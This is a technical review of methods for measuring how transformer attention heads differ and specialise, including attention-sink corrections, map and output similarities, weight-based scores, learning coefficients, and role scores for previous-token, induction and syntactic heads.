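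To see how often this happens, they took 50,000 sets of three heads from each of ten trained models and checked which of two heads was closer to the third. Dropping the sink changed the answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was lowest in an image model with hardly any sink and highest in the Llama models, where it was close to the 50% expected if the answers with and without the sink were unrelated. They compared heads by their average rows, using a geometric mean that exaggerates the sink, but with ordinary averages the range was still 18% to 45%. Comparing heads row by row, as Clark and colleagues did, could give different rates.

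Papamichalis and Ruane also grouped BERT's heads using the same kind of distances as Clark and colleagues. The groupings with and without the sink agreed barely better than chance. The most prominent group, 68 heads that attend mainly to the separator token at the end of each passage, largely broke up when Papamichalis and Ruane dropped the sink. They call this group an artefact of keeping the sink, which seems too strong, because those heads do attend to the separator. However, Clark and colleagues had already suggested that the heads do this when their usual function doesn't apply, so the shared pattern is weak evidence that they have the same function.

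### What the remedies discard

As with entropy, the simplest remedy is to drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights. The second pair in the table then has a cosine of 0 and a divergence of 0.69 nats. But this discards information about how active each head is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is what the rescaled weights would give, multiplied by one minus the sink weight. Dropping the sink removes this multiplier, so a head that is nearly always inactive counts as much as one that is always active.

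Removing the sink and rescaling the row also changes the row substantially. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) proves that the divergence between a row and its shortened, rescaled version depends only on the weight removed. For a sink with a weight of 0.8, this divergence is 0.42 nats, three times the original divergence between the two heads. Researchers must also decide which tokens count as the sink. In Papamichalis and Ruane's models, dropping the first four tokens instead of only the first changed between 1% and 21% of the judgements based on divergence.

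A compromise is to drop the sink and weight each row by the attention the heads put on other tokens. Suppose two heads are compared on two rows. In the first row, both heads put 0.99 on the sink and the remaining 0.01 on different tokens. In the second, both put 0.2 on the sink and 0.8 on the same token. Without the sink, the divergences are 0.69 and 0 nats. Their unweighted average is 0.35, although nearly all the non-sink attention is on the same token. The weighted average is 0.01. This weighting discards what the heads do in rows where most of their attention is on the sink. It also misses cases where one head attends mostly to the sink and the other does not, unless the sink weights are compared separately.

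A third option is centring, which subtracts the layer's average map from each head's map before comparing them. This removes any sink that all heads share equally, along with everything else they have in common. But the centred maps of a layer always add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines. If the centred maps have equal norms, their average cosine is exactly −1/(M − 1) for M heads, however much the original maps differ. With two heads, it is always −1. The layer average of centred cosines is therefore almost useless for measuring diversity.

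One can instead subtract the average from each head and count the independent directions in which the heads vary. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) does this with similarities computed from the heads' weights, and takes the exponential of an entropy to get an effective number of directions. That number does not depend on the size of the differences, so heads that differ from their average only by tiny random amounts can still score high.

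Papamichalis and Ruane prefer to centre the logarithms of the non-sink weights in each row. The resulting distance does not depend on the sink, and rescaling all the attention scores by a common factor does not change which heads are closest. However, the distance depends only on ratios between weights, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, though the smaller rise would usually have far less effect on the head's output.

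The best remedy depends on the model. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that looked most redundant, meaning those with the closest neighbours. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing heads chosen by divergence raised the perplexity from 15 to 2,094 when the divergence included the sink, and to 71 when it did not. In Pythia-1.4B, the perplexity rose from 20 to 33 with the sink included and to 593 without it. They found a rule, based on how much the sink weight varies between heads, that separated the two kinds of language model. When they tested it on three new models, it was right for one, wrong for another, and made no prediction for the third. For now, it seems safest to report the sink weight and the distance without the sink separately.

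### Clusters and chance

A layer average also hides how similarity varies across pairs of heads. For example, a layer might have eight heads in two groups of four, with identical rows within each group and no overlap between the groups. Of the 28 pairs, 12 have a cosine of 1 and 16 have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.43. A layer in which every pair has a cosine of 0.43 has the same average, although it has no groups and no exact copies.

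The divergence for the whole layer has the same weakness. It is ln 2 for the two groups of four, where six of the eight heads are exact copies of others. It is also ln 2 for a layer in which no two heads attend in the same way, if each of the eight puts two thirds of its weight on a shared sink and one third on a token of its own, because (1/3) ln 8 = ln 2.

The full table of pairwise distances shows differences that an average can hide, and so do plots like the one Clark and colleagues drew. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) groups BERT's heads automatically instead of averaging them. Reporting just the smallest and largest values in a layer also helps. *HydraHead* gives the minimum, mean and maximum similarity between the outputs of heads in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, and in many layers the minimum is near zero, which the mean alone would not reveal. Averaging over tokens can also hide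 differences, since two heads may agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few. *RealFormer* (2020) therefore plots the whole distribution of divergences over tokens for each pair of heads it compares.

High diversity can also easily arise by chance. Suppose each of two heads puts 0.93 of its weight on a token chosen at random from eight. Seven times out of eight, they choose different tokens and their divergence is 0.60 nats, the same as for the first pair in the table above. The expected divergence is 0.52 nats. With longer texts, random choices coincide less often, so the expected divergence is closer to the maximum. A high divergence therefore shows that heads differ, but not that they have divided up any work.

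However, the heads of an untrained model can also look alike. If their attention scores are random and vary very little, every head attends almost evenly. For long rows with independent, normally distributed scores, the expected cosine between two heads is roughly exp(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This gives 0.99 for σ = 0.1 and 0.37 for σ = 1. A rise in diversity during training may therefore only mean that the scores vary more.

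A useful null baseline should keep each head's attention as concentrated as it was. One option is to shuffle the weights in each row among the unmasked tokens, separately for each head, and then recompute the distances. This leaves every entropy unchanged but removes any relation between the heads, including a shared sink, so it makes most sense after dropping the sink. If the real heads are no further apart than the shuffled ones, their sharpness is enough to explain the distance. Heads can also be closer together than chance and still be specialised, for example if they attend to the same few important words for different purposes. *RealFormer* uses a different baseline, comparing heads with the same number in adjacent layers of a standard BERT, where there is no reason to expect them to correspond.

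## Measures taken from head outputs, weights and the loss

A distance between attention maps compares only where heads attend. In "The cat sat down", two heads might both put all their weight on "cat", while one copies that the word is singular and the other copies that it names an animal. The distance between their maps is zero, even though their different value and output matrices make them pass on different information.

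Different attention maps can also produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have value vectors of length one, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A row with all its weight on the middle token gives an output of 1, and so does a row that splits its weight evenly between the other two. The two rows put weight on entirely different tokens, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum. Real value vectors are longer, but many different rows still produce the same output when a text has many more tokens than a value vector has entries.

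### Correlation between outputs

The obvious alternative is to compare what the heads produce. Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this for a speech recogniser with 17 attention layers of eight heads. They defined the output correlation between heads m and n as

d(m, n) = (1/T) Σₜ cos(yₘₜ, yₙₜ)

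where yₘₜ is head m's output at time step t and T is the number of steps. They turned the correlations between a layer's N heads into a diversity penalty:

penalty = (1/N²) Σₘ Σₙ (d(m, n) − I(m, n))²

Here I(m, n) is 1 when m and n are the same head and 0 otherwise, so only pairs of different heads contribute. Because of the square, a correlation of −1 counts as equally redundant to a correlation of 1, which makes sense because the next matrix can easily flip a sign. Eight identical heads would have a penalty of 56/64, or 0.875.

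Audhkhasi and colleagues applied the same formula to the attention maps. Summed over the 17 layers, the penalty was 6.37 for the maps and 0.19 for the outputs. These totals correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.65 between the maps of two heads and 0.11 between their outputs. The heads seem to attend to the same moments of speech but extract different information from them.

That may be true, but the low output correlation is weak evidence for it, because the researchers compared the outputs before multiplying them by the output matrix, when each head still has its own arbitrary coordinate system. With a model width of 512 and eight heads, an output would normally have 64 entries. Even identical outputs, if expressed in unrelated coordinate systems of that size, would typically have a correlation of at most 1/√64, or 0.125. Multiplying each head's output by its part of the output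 matrix before comparing them would put all the outputs in the same coordinates.

The researchers also added the penalty to the training loss. On the harder of two test sets, the word error rate fell from 5.2% to between 5.0% and 5.1%, whether they penalised similar outputs, maps, queries, keys or values. The largest relative improvement, 6%, was on the development data they also used to tune the penalty's strength. In the penalised models, the total similarity between maps fell from about 6 to 0.4. Removing most of this similarity therefore improved accuracy only slightly. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of the difference could come from the training seed.

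Linear prediction can compare heads that use different coordinates, because the fitted map translates between them. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on web text, the keys of five reference heads explained an average of about 76% of the variance in other heads' keys. However, predictable heads are not always replaceable. Storing keys and values for only the reference heads and reconstructing the rest halved the memory needed, but two of the models lost about five percentage points of accuracy across five benchmarks. Reconstructing values did much more harm than reconstructing keys.

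### Weighting attention by what it carries

Another approach keeps the attention map but corrects its weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum of transformed token vectors:

output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the current vector of token j, and b_V is a learned constant. They replace each weight with the length of the vector that token j contributes, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. Because f includes the output matrix, this length does not depend on the head's internal coordinates, unlike the length of a raw value vector.

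Suppose an attention row assigns a weight of 0.8 to a sink whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to "cat", whose transformed vector has length 2. Multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.08 and 0.4, so "cat" accounts for five sixths of the total despite receiving a fifth of the attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. The separator token received a lot of attention but contributed little. Across its occurrences, the attention weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. Common words also contributed less because their vectors were shorter. A word's frequency rank (higher for rarer words) had a correlation of 0.75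 with the length of f(x), but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

They then tested the measure against human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer of a translation model, taking the source word with the largest weight gave an alignment error of 29.8%, averaged over five models trained from different seeds. Taking the word with the largest contribution reduced the error to 25.0%. Using only the head with the largest average contribution was less reliable, with errors of 24% to 26% in four of the five models and 77.5% in the other.

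Value-weighted attention still ignores direction. If a head gives an attention weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with opposite transformed vectors, both contributions look large but the output is zero. Two heads can also have the same value-weighted map but write different information. Value weighting is therefore more useful for judging how concentrated or active a head is than whether two heads do the same thing.

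### Comparing weights without any text

All these measures depend on the texts a researcher chooses. Weight-based measures need no text, but they describe what heads could exchange instead of what they do exchange on real inputs. The best known is the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which estimates how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes:

composition score = ‖W_early · W_late‖ / (‖W_early‖ · ‖W_late‖)

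W_early is the earlier head's value-output product. W_late is the later head's value-output product or its query-key product. The query-key product is transposed when testing whether the earlier head affects the later head's keys. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. Suppose an earlier head writes to directions 1 and 2 of the residual stream with strengths 10 and 1. If a later head reads directions 2 and 3 with equal strength, the score is 0.07. If it reads directions 1 and 3 instead, the score is 0.70, although the two heads share one direction in both cases.

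Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the sets of directions. For each head it takes the subspace that one weight matrix spans, such as all the directions to which the output matrix can write. It then adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles, which are the angles between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on:

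PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ = ‖UᵀU′‖²

The columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The kernel ranges from 0 to the number of dimensions in each subspace and acts as a soft count of shared dimensions. Its value is 1 in both versions of the example, and changing a head's internal coordinates doesn't affect it.

The drawback of discarding strength is that a direction a head barely uses counts as much as its main one, so whether the kernel is an improvement has to be tested. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested it on GPT-2-small, where earlier work had found heads that help the model complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads on this basis, ranked all pairs of an earlier and a later head by each measure, and checked how highly the labelled heads ranked.

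The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The other baselines included Procrustes similarity, which compares two weight matrices after the best possible rotation.

| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
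| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

On average, the composition score hardly did better than chance. The kernel's strongest links included those from a head that suppresses the repeated name to three heads that copy the other name into the answer, which the earlier work had established by experiment. The composition score's strongest links more often involved unlabelled heads in early layers. The two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the links a researcher would follow up.

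In a two-layer model, the kernel also linked both main previous-token heads to the keys of the top induction head, while the composition score found only one of these links. But the kernel missed some known connections in GPT-2-small and did poorly on links to values (see table). It beat the composition score on two other models with under a billion parameters, though all these tests use labels from the same task. With grouped-query attention, heads that share key and value matrices get the same score on any comparison that uses only those matrices.

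Kernel values can be compared with the overlap expected by chance. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2-small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the expected overlap is 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. An overlap of 6 would be far above chance, although the heads would share less than a tenth of their dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as a strict significance test, because even the pairings closest to random had a spread that differed from the theoretical one.

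### How tightly the loss constrains a head

A fourth approach measures how much freedom a head's weights have before the model's loss rises. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, take the idea from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Hold the rest of the model fixed, and let V(t) be the volume of settings of the head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance halves:

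λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches 0

If a head had one weight w and the loss rose as w², the allowed range would be proportional to √t. Halving t would divide the range by √2, so λ would be 1/2. If the loss rose as w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ would be 1/4, and if w had no effect, λ would be 0. A head with 100 weights that affected the loss independently and quadratically would have a λ of 50. A high value means that many aspects of the head must be set precisely, so Wang and colleagues treat λ as a measure of the head's complexity.

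Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a real head, so they estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program repeatedly moves the head's weights slightly downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at the trained weights)

where nβ, which they set to 30, controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. If the samples have an average loss 0.5 above that of the trained weights, the estimate is 15.

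The formula works because noise moves the weights less in steep directions than in shallow ones. Without the pull, steepness and distance would offset each other, and every quadratic direction would contribute exactly 1/2. With the pull strength of 200 that Wang and colleagues used, a quadratic direction with curvature a contributes ½ × 30a/(30a + 200), which is close to 1/2 when a is 100 but only 0.07 when a is 1. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions steep enough to register, and the cut-off depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues accept that the absolute values may be wrong and rely on the order of the heads. The theory also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training.

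The researchers measured the 16 heads of a small language model, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, throughout its training. The model has two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. They call the other 11 multigram heads, because switching them off mainly harms the prediction of common token sequences, including sequences with gaps. Three of these specialise in matching pairs such as brackets or "neither … nor". When the researchers grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed over training, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to end training with higher coefficients.

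Wang and colleagues say that they could not have grouped the heads confidently without the curves, using only the final values. They chose the number of groups by eye, with only eight curves per layer. A method that needs less computation ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order. It replaces each head's activations with those from another text and records the rise in loss.

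### Restricting the data

The coefficient becomes more informative when researchers compute the loss on one kind of text. If a head matters for code, changing its weights should raise the loss on code more than on general text. Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads had higher coefficients on code, where names and syntax often repeat, and that the second-layer multigram heads had lower ones. The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Switching that head off did the most harm to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code.

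They also isolated simple sequences by measuring the loss against the predictions of a one-layer model, which restricts the data to what that simpler model can predict. Between about steps 6,500 and 8,500 of a 50,000-step run, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads on this data began to fall, although these heads still seemed to be predicting sequences. The researchers suspected that the heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, which would let the model handle more complex sequences.

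To test this, they used a second-layer head that matches brackets. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input to the bracket head. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when the coefficients began to change. On simple brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. Composition scores between the two sets of multigram heads also began to rise soon after the coefficients began to fall. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the multigram circuit. The bracket test is stronger evidence for it than the coefficients, which were mainly useful for deciding where to look.

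They repeated the measurements on three more models trained with new seeds. All four models had one current-token head. Two models had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two had one of each. Groups fitted to the first model's curves mostly fit the other models too, with a few errors, such as a previous-token head grouped as a current-token head. So the types were more consistent across models than the number of heads of each type. The repeated measurements covered the curves and types, but the bracket experiments used only the original model.

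Later work measures a head's susceptibility to each predicted token instead of to a chosen dataset. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines this as minus the covariance, over sampled weights, between a quantity tied to the head and the loss on that token relative to the average loss. *Structural Inference* (2025) found that averages of these values had a correlation of 0.96 with the heads' susceptibilities to whole datasets. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied the method to the same two-layer model and three retrained versions of it. Most of the evidence for these measures so far comes from very small models.

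### A case where the answer is known

Nobody knows how the heads in a trained language model truly divide the work, so it is hard to say which measure is right. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a model in which the true division is known. The heads must find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, the same task that Catteau and colleagues later studied with limited data. Each head has a single trainable vector k, and a token's attention score is its dot product with k. The heads copy tokens unchanged, and the layer averages their outputs.

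With unlimited fresh data, training has two phases. First, all the heads align with the part of the signal that is the same in every sequence, and none specialises. They stay alike until tiny differences from their random starting weights grow large enough to separate them. In a simulation with 10,000-dimensional tokens, the shared phase began at about time 1 and the heads separated at about time 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The exact moment varied between runs.

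When several signals differ in strength, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest. With two signals that vary independently and four heads, each head learns one of the four combinations of signs, so even in this simple model a head cannot be matched to a single signal.

Some heads can remain redundant or poorly aligned, which is harmful here because a head that doesn't match the current signal cannot be switched off and so adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues show that normalising the weights across all heads together lets the matching heads dominate. Heads trained this way also tend to learn one signal each. In a related theory of regression from examples in the prompt, redundant heads eventually become harmless, so the harm depends on the model.

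The table checks the measures described so far against the two-head case, which has one constant signal and one equally strong signal that flips its sign. It assumes idealised heads that start with small random weights. The row for fitting noise describes the phase that Catteau and colleagues found with limited data.

| State of the two heads | Projection kernel between their vectors | Distance between maps | Alignment with the flipping signal |
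|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Shared phase | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Differ by fitting noise | Below 1 | Above 0 | Near 0 |
| Specialised | Near 0 | Above 0 | Opposite signs |

The distance between maps rises both when the heads specialise and when they fit noise. The kernel is near 0 both before training and after specialisation, so we cannot distinguish the two from a single value. The kernel also does not depend on sign. Without the constant signal, the heads would learn opposite vectors, k and −k. These span the same line, so the kernel would be 1 even though the heads respond to opposite signals.

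Entropy would fall as the heads learned to find the signal, but it would not show the division of labour, because each head attends sharply on half of the sequences and their average entropies match. Measures based on outputs add nothing in this model, because its tokens have nearly equal lengths and are almost perpendicular, and the heads copy them unchanged. Value-weighted attention is therefore roughly attention times a constant, and the cosine between two outputs is roughly the cosine between their attention rows.

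A loss-based measure should work if restricted to sequences with one sign, since the loss there would depend more on how well the matching head finds the signal. However, the sign is hidden, so a researcher would have to guess that the data should be split by sign. The loss also depends on the noise that a redundant head adds, so a coefficient above zero would not show that the head was useful.

Only the alignment in the last column identifies the specialised state by itself, and computing it requires knowing the signal. In real text, researchers can replace the signal with a relation they can label. Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models from scratch on datasets of different sizes and measured how often the best heads linked words to their grammatical parents. Averaged over five runs, this rate rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, and the error on new text fell abruptly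 over the same range.

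## Scoring heads for named roles

To score a head for a role, a researcher decides which tokens a head with that role should attend to. For a previous-token head, the target is the token just before the current one. For a head that links objects to verbs, the target is the verb, so the text needs grammatical labels. The score measures how much of the head's attention falls on the targets, or how often its largest attention weight does. The researcher must also choose the score a head needs to qualify for the role, and early studies used different thresholds for different roles.

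### Previous-token heads

The usual score is the average weight on the previous token:

previous-token score = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and n is the number of tokens. Under a causal mask, a head that attends evenly scores 0.25 on an eight-token text but 0.06 on a 64-token text, so a score of 0.25 is notable only on the longer text.

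The score also depends on the kind of text used. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, computed it on text like the model's training data. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the heads GPT-2-small uses to complete a sentence with the right name, used random tokens instead. Neighbouring random tokens have no grammatical link, so a head can score well only by attending to position. The study's two previous-token heads had the highest scores of the model's 144 heads.

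Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five that did so for the next token. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as one token back, at least 90% of the time.

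These rules can give different results. A head that always gives 0.3 to the previous token and less to every other token meets the 90% rule but not the 50% one. A head that gives the previous token all its weight 60% of the time, and none otherwise, meets only the 50% rule. The positional heads that Voita and colleagues found satisfy both, because their largest weight averaged above 0.8, so they must have put at least 0.7 of their attention on the favoured position on average. But both rules miss heads that perform the role only occasionally, such as the Gemma 7B head that attends to the previous token only when it is an apostrophe.

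### Syntactic and delimiter heads

Clark and colleagues treated each head as a predictor of grammatical relations. For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention and checked whether the two had a given relation. They compared the heads with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the fixed rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4%, but the fixed rule reached 70.2%, so the head's accuracy is not evidence that it tracks the grammatical relation.

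Voita and colleagues used a similar baseline and called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher. This could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. Their best head for linking adverbs to verbs scored 52% against a baseline of 46%, which is enough on the second reading but not on the first. On either reading, a head can count as syntactic with much lower accuracy than it would need to count as positional. A head that finds a verb's subject 45% of the time can qualify as syntactic because the baseline is 35%, but a head that attends to the previous token 85% of the time does not qualify as positional.

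The baseline is needed because related words are often neighbours. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for heads that link verbs to subjects and nouns to pronouns, but the candidates it found were heads that attend to adjacent tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) accounted for this by measuring attention from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, then subtracting the head's general attention to the previous token. In a model with 410 million parameters, 11 heads still showed a significant preference for the disambiguating word.

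The targets for a delimiter role are the tokens that mark the boundaries of the input. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator tokens. Most of the inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so uniform attention would have given the separators 1/64. But Clark and colleagues also found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on the loss. A high delimiter score may therefore mean that a head is inactive.

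### Induction heads

In "red box sky pen red", an induction head attends from the second "red" to "box", the token that followed the first "red", and makes "box" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where only the repetition can make one token likelier than another. If a sequence of L random tokens appears twice, the score is

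induction score = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − L + 1), for i from L + 1 to 2L − 1

With L = 4, token 5 should attend to token 2, as in the example. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) gives this formula and a duplicate-token score, which uses A(i, i − L) to measure attention to the earlier copy itself.

Many papers call the induction score the prefix-matching score, but they do not all define it the same way. Olsson and colleagues define it using tokens that the current token followed, which would be the token before the earlier copy. Their next sentence, however, describes the token that induction would predict, which comes after the copy. A correction in September 2022 did not remove this mismatch. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes the score as attention to the earlier copy itself. By that definition, a head that attends only to earlier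 copies of the current token scores 1, whereas the formula above gives it 0.

Papers also average the attention weights differently. Olsson and colleagues showed each sequence of 25 tokens four times, so a token in the last copy has three possible targets. They describe the score as the average over all the relevant attention weights. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) instead add up the weights on each token's targets, then average over tokens. Tokens in the second, third and fourth copies have one, two and three targets, or two on average. A perfect induction head therefore scores 1 when the weights are added up first, but only 0.5 if Olsson and colleagues' description is taken literally.

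Attention sinks affect these scores too. Olsson and colleagues put a start token before the sequence because some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored unusually low without one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reduces the influence of sinks by computing its scores from value-weighted attention.

A high induction score meets only half of the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues also require copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, and they measure this separately.

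### One score for every role

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, objected that studies used different scores and thresholds for different roles, and proposed a single score. They call a role's target tokens its attention sieve. For one reading token, the sieve bias is

β = (total weight on the sieve / tokens in the sieve) / (total weight on the input / tokens in the input)

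Since the weights in a row add up to 1, this simplifies to β = n·w/k, where w is the total attention on the sieve, k is the number of tokens in it and n is the number of tokens in the input. If a head attends evenly, β is 1 for every role. Pande and colleagues assign a role to a head when its average β for that role is convincingly above 3.

The table gives the scores of a made-up head that always divides its attention the same way. The local sieve contains the reading token and the two tokens on each side of it, and the object's verb lies outside the sieve.

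| Role | Tokens in sieve | Attention on sieve | β, 20-token input | β, 40-token input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Delimiter | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Object to verb | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |

On the 20-token input, only the delimiter role passes the threshold, though the head gives more attention to neighbouring tokens than to delimiters. On the 40-token input, all three roles pass. The score cannot exceed n/k, so no head can pass as local on an input of fewer than 15 tokens. Using the same threshold for every role therefore doesn't make the roles comparable unless the inputs have similar lengths and the sieves have similar sizes.

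A sink shifts every score. If we drop the two delimiters from the 20-token input and rescale the other weights, the local and object scores both rise from 2 to 3. With a stronger sink, a head could send all its remaining attention to its neighbours and still score below 1, as if it were avoiding them. With a causal mask, n has to be the number of visible tokens. If n is the length of the whole text instead, a head that attends evenly to the visible tokens in an eight-token text scores 1.96 for the previous-token role, when it should score 1.

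The score β compares the average attention to tokens in the sieve with the average over all tokens, although Pande and colleagues describe a score of 3 as three times the attention that tokens outside the sieve receive. For a five-token sieve in a 20-token input, a score of 3 means that each token in the sieve gets, on average, nine times as much attention as each token outside. A shorter account by Pande (2021), in *The Heads Hypothesis*, correctly explains a score of 5 as five times what uniform attention would give.

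### Averages and the significance test

A head's score varies from one input to another. Pande and colleagues found that the distribution could be broad and skewed, so that a few very high scores pulled up the average. They show one head with an average above 3 that they did not think deserved the role. To guard against this, they computed the score on 1,000 inputs and ran a one-sided test of whether the true mean exceeds 3:

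z = (average β − 3) / (s / √N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of inputs. They assign the role if z is above about 1.64, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. With s = 4 and 1,000 inputs, the average score has to exceed 3.21.

The test accounts for uncertainty about the mean but does not check whether the head behaves consistently. Suppose a head scores 1.5 on 90% of inputs and 18 on the rest, averaging 3.15. With 1,000 inputs, the p-value is 0.17 and the head does not get the role. With 5,000 inputs in the same proportions, the p-value is 0.02 and the head gets the role, although it still scores 1.5 on most inputs. The median score, or the share of inputs above the threshold, would show the problem directly.

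The test also made little difference to the results. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. A p-value below 0.05 requires an average above 3, and one above 0.95 requires an average below 3, so comparing the average with 3 would have given the same answer in at least 98% of cases. Outliers did make the average misleading, but so rarely that the choice of threshold matters much more. Pande and colleagues chose 3 because it is the first whole number above the mean of all their scores, about 2.8, a choice they accept is partly subjective. They also defend it by citing the clear split in p-values, but with 1,000 inputs many other thresholds would probably produce a similar split.

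### What the sieve scores found in BERT

Pande and colleagues applied the test to four versions of BERT, each fine-tuned (trained further) on a different language task. On average, 73% of heads qualified as delimiter heads and only 9% had no role. The 73% figure is high partly because the delimiter sieve is small. In a 40-token input with three delimiters, a head reaches a score of 3 by giving them only 23% of its attention.

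Many heads had more than one role. Across the four tasks, between 42% and 89% of syntactic heads were also local, and the two scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Pande and colleagues say this happens because grammatically related words tend to be close together. The sieve bias makes the overlap worse because, unlike the comparisons by Clark and Voita, it has no baseline for position. A measure called lift, from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), would help because it divides the attention on a token by the head's average attention at a similar distance. A head whose attention depends only on distance would then score about 1 for any grammatical role.

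In three of the four models, heads with several roles were most common in layers 5 to 9, but in the model for detecting duplicate questions they were more common in early layers. Each model processed text from its own task, so differences in the texts could explain this. In the last three layers, delimiter roles were often the only roles found.

Fine-tuning changed scores mainly in the last four layers. Attention to the separator fell, and the average score rose for the block role (attending within the same sentence). Pande and colleagues take this as evidence that heads attend to the separator when they have no other function to perform, and that fine-tuning gives some of them one. This interpretation is reasonable, though attention weights sum to one, so some other weights have to rise when the separator's weight falls.

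The results for block heads are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If the two sentences in an input have a and b tokens, β is at most n/a for a token in the first and n/b for a token in the second. Ignoring the delimiters, the maximum average over all the reading tokens is 2, whatever the lengths of the sentences. No head should therefore reach 3 on inputs of ordinary length, yet Pande and colleagues report block heads for all three tasks with paired sentences. Their calculation must have differed from this one, perhaps in how it combined tokens or counted the length of the input.

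### Testing many heads at once

Pande and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 heads for each role at the 0.05 level, and they mention no correction for multiple tests. If every head had a true mean of exactly 3, the threshold, about seven would pass per role by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Seven is a worst case, because a head well below the threshold is very unlikely to pass by chance, and their p-values suggest that few heads were near it. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 144 heads, this raises the required average in the earlier example from 3.21 to 3.43, a smaller change than moving the threshold from 3 to 4.

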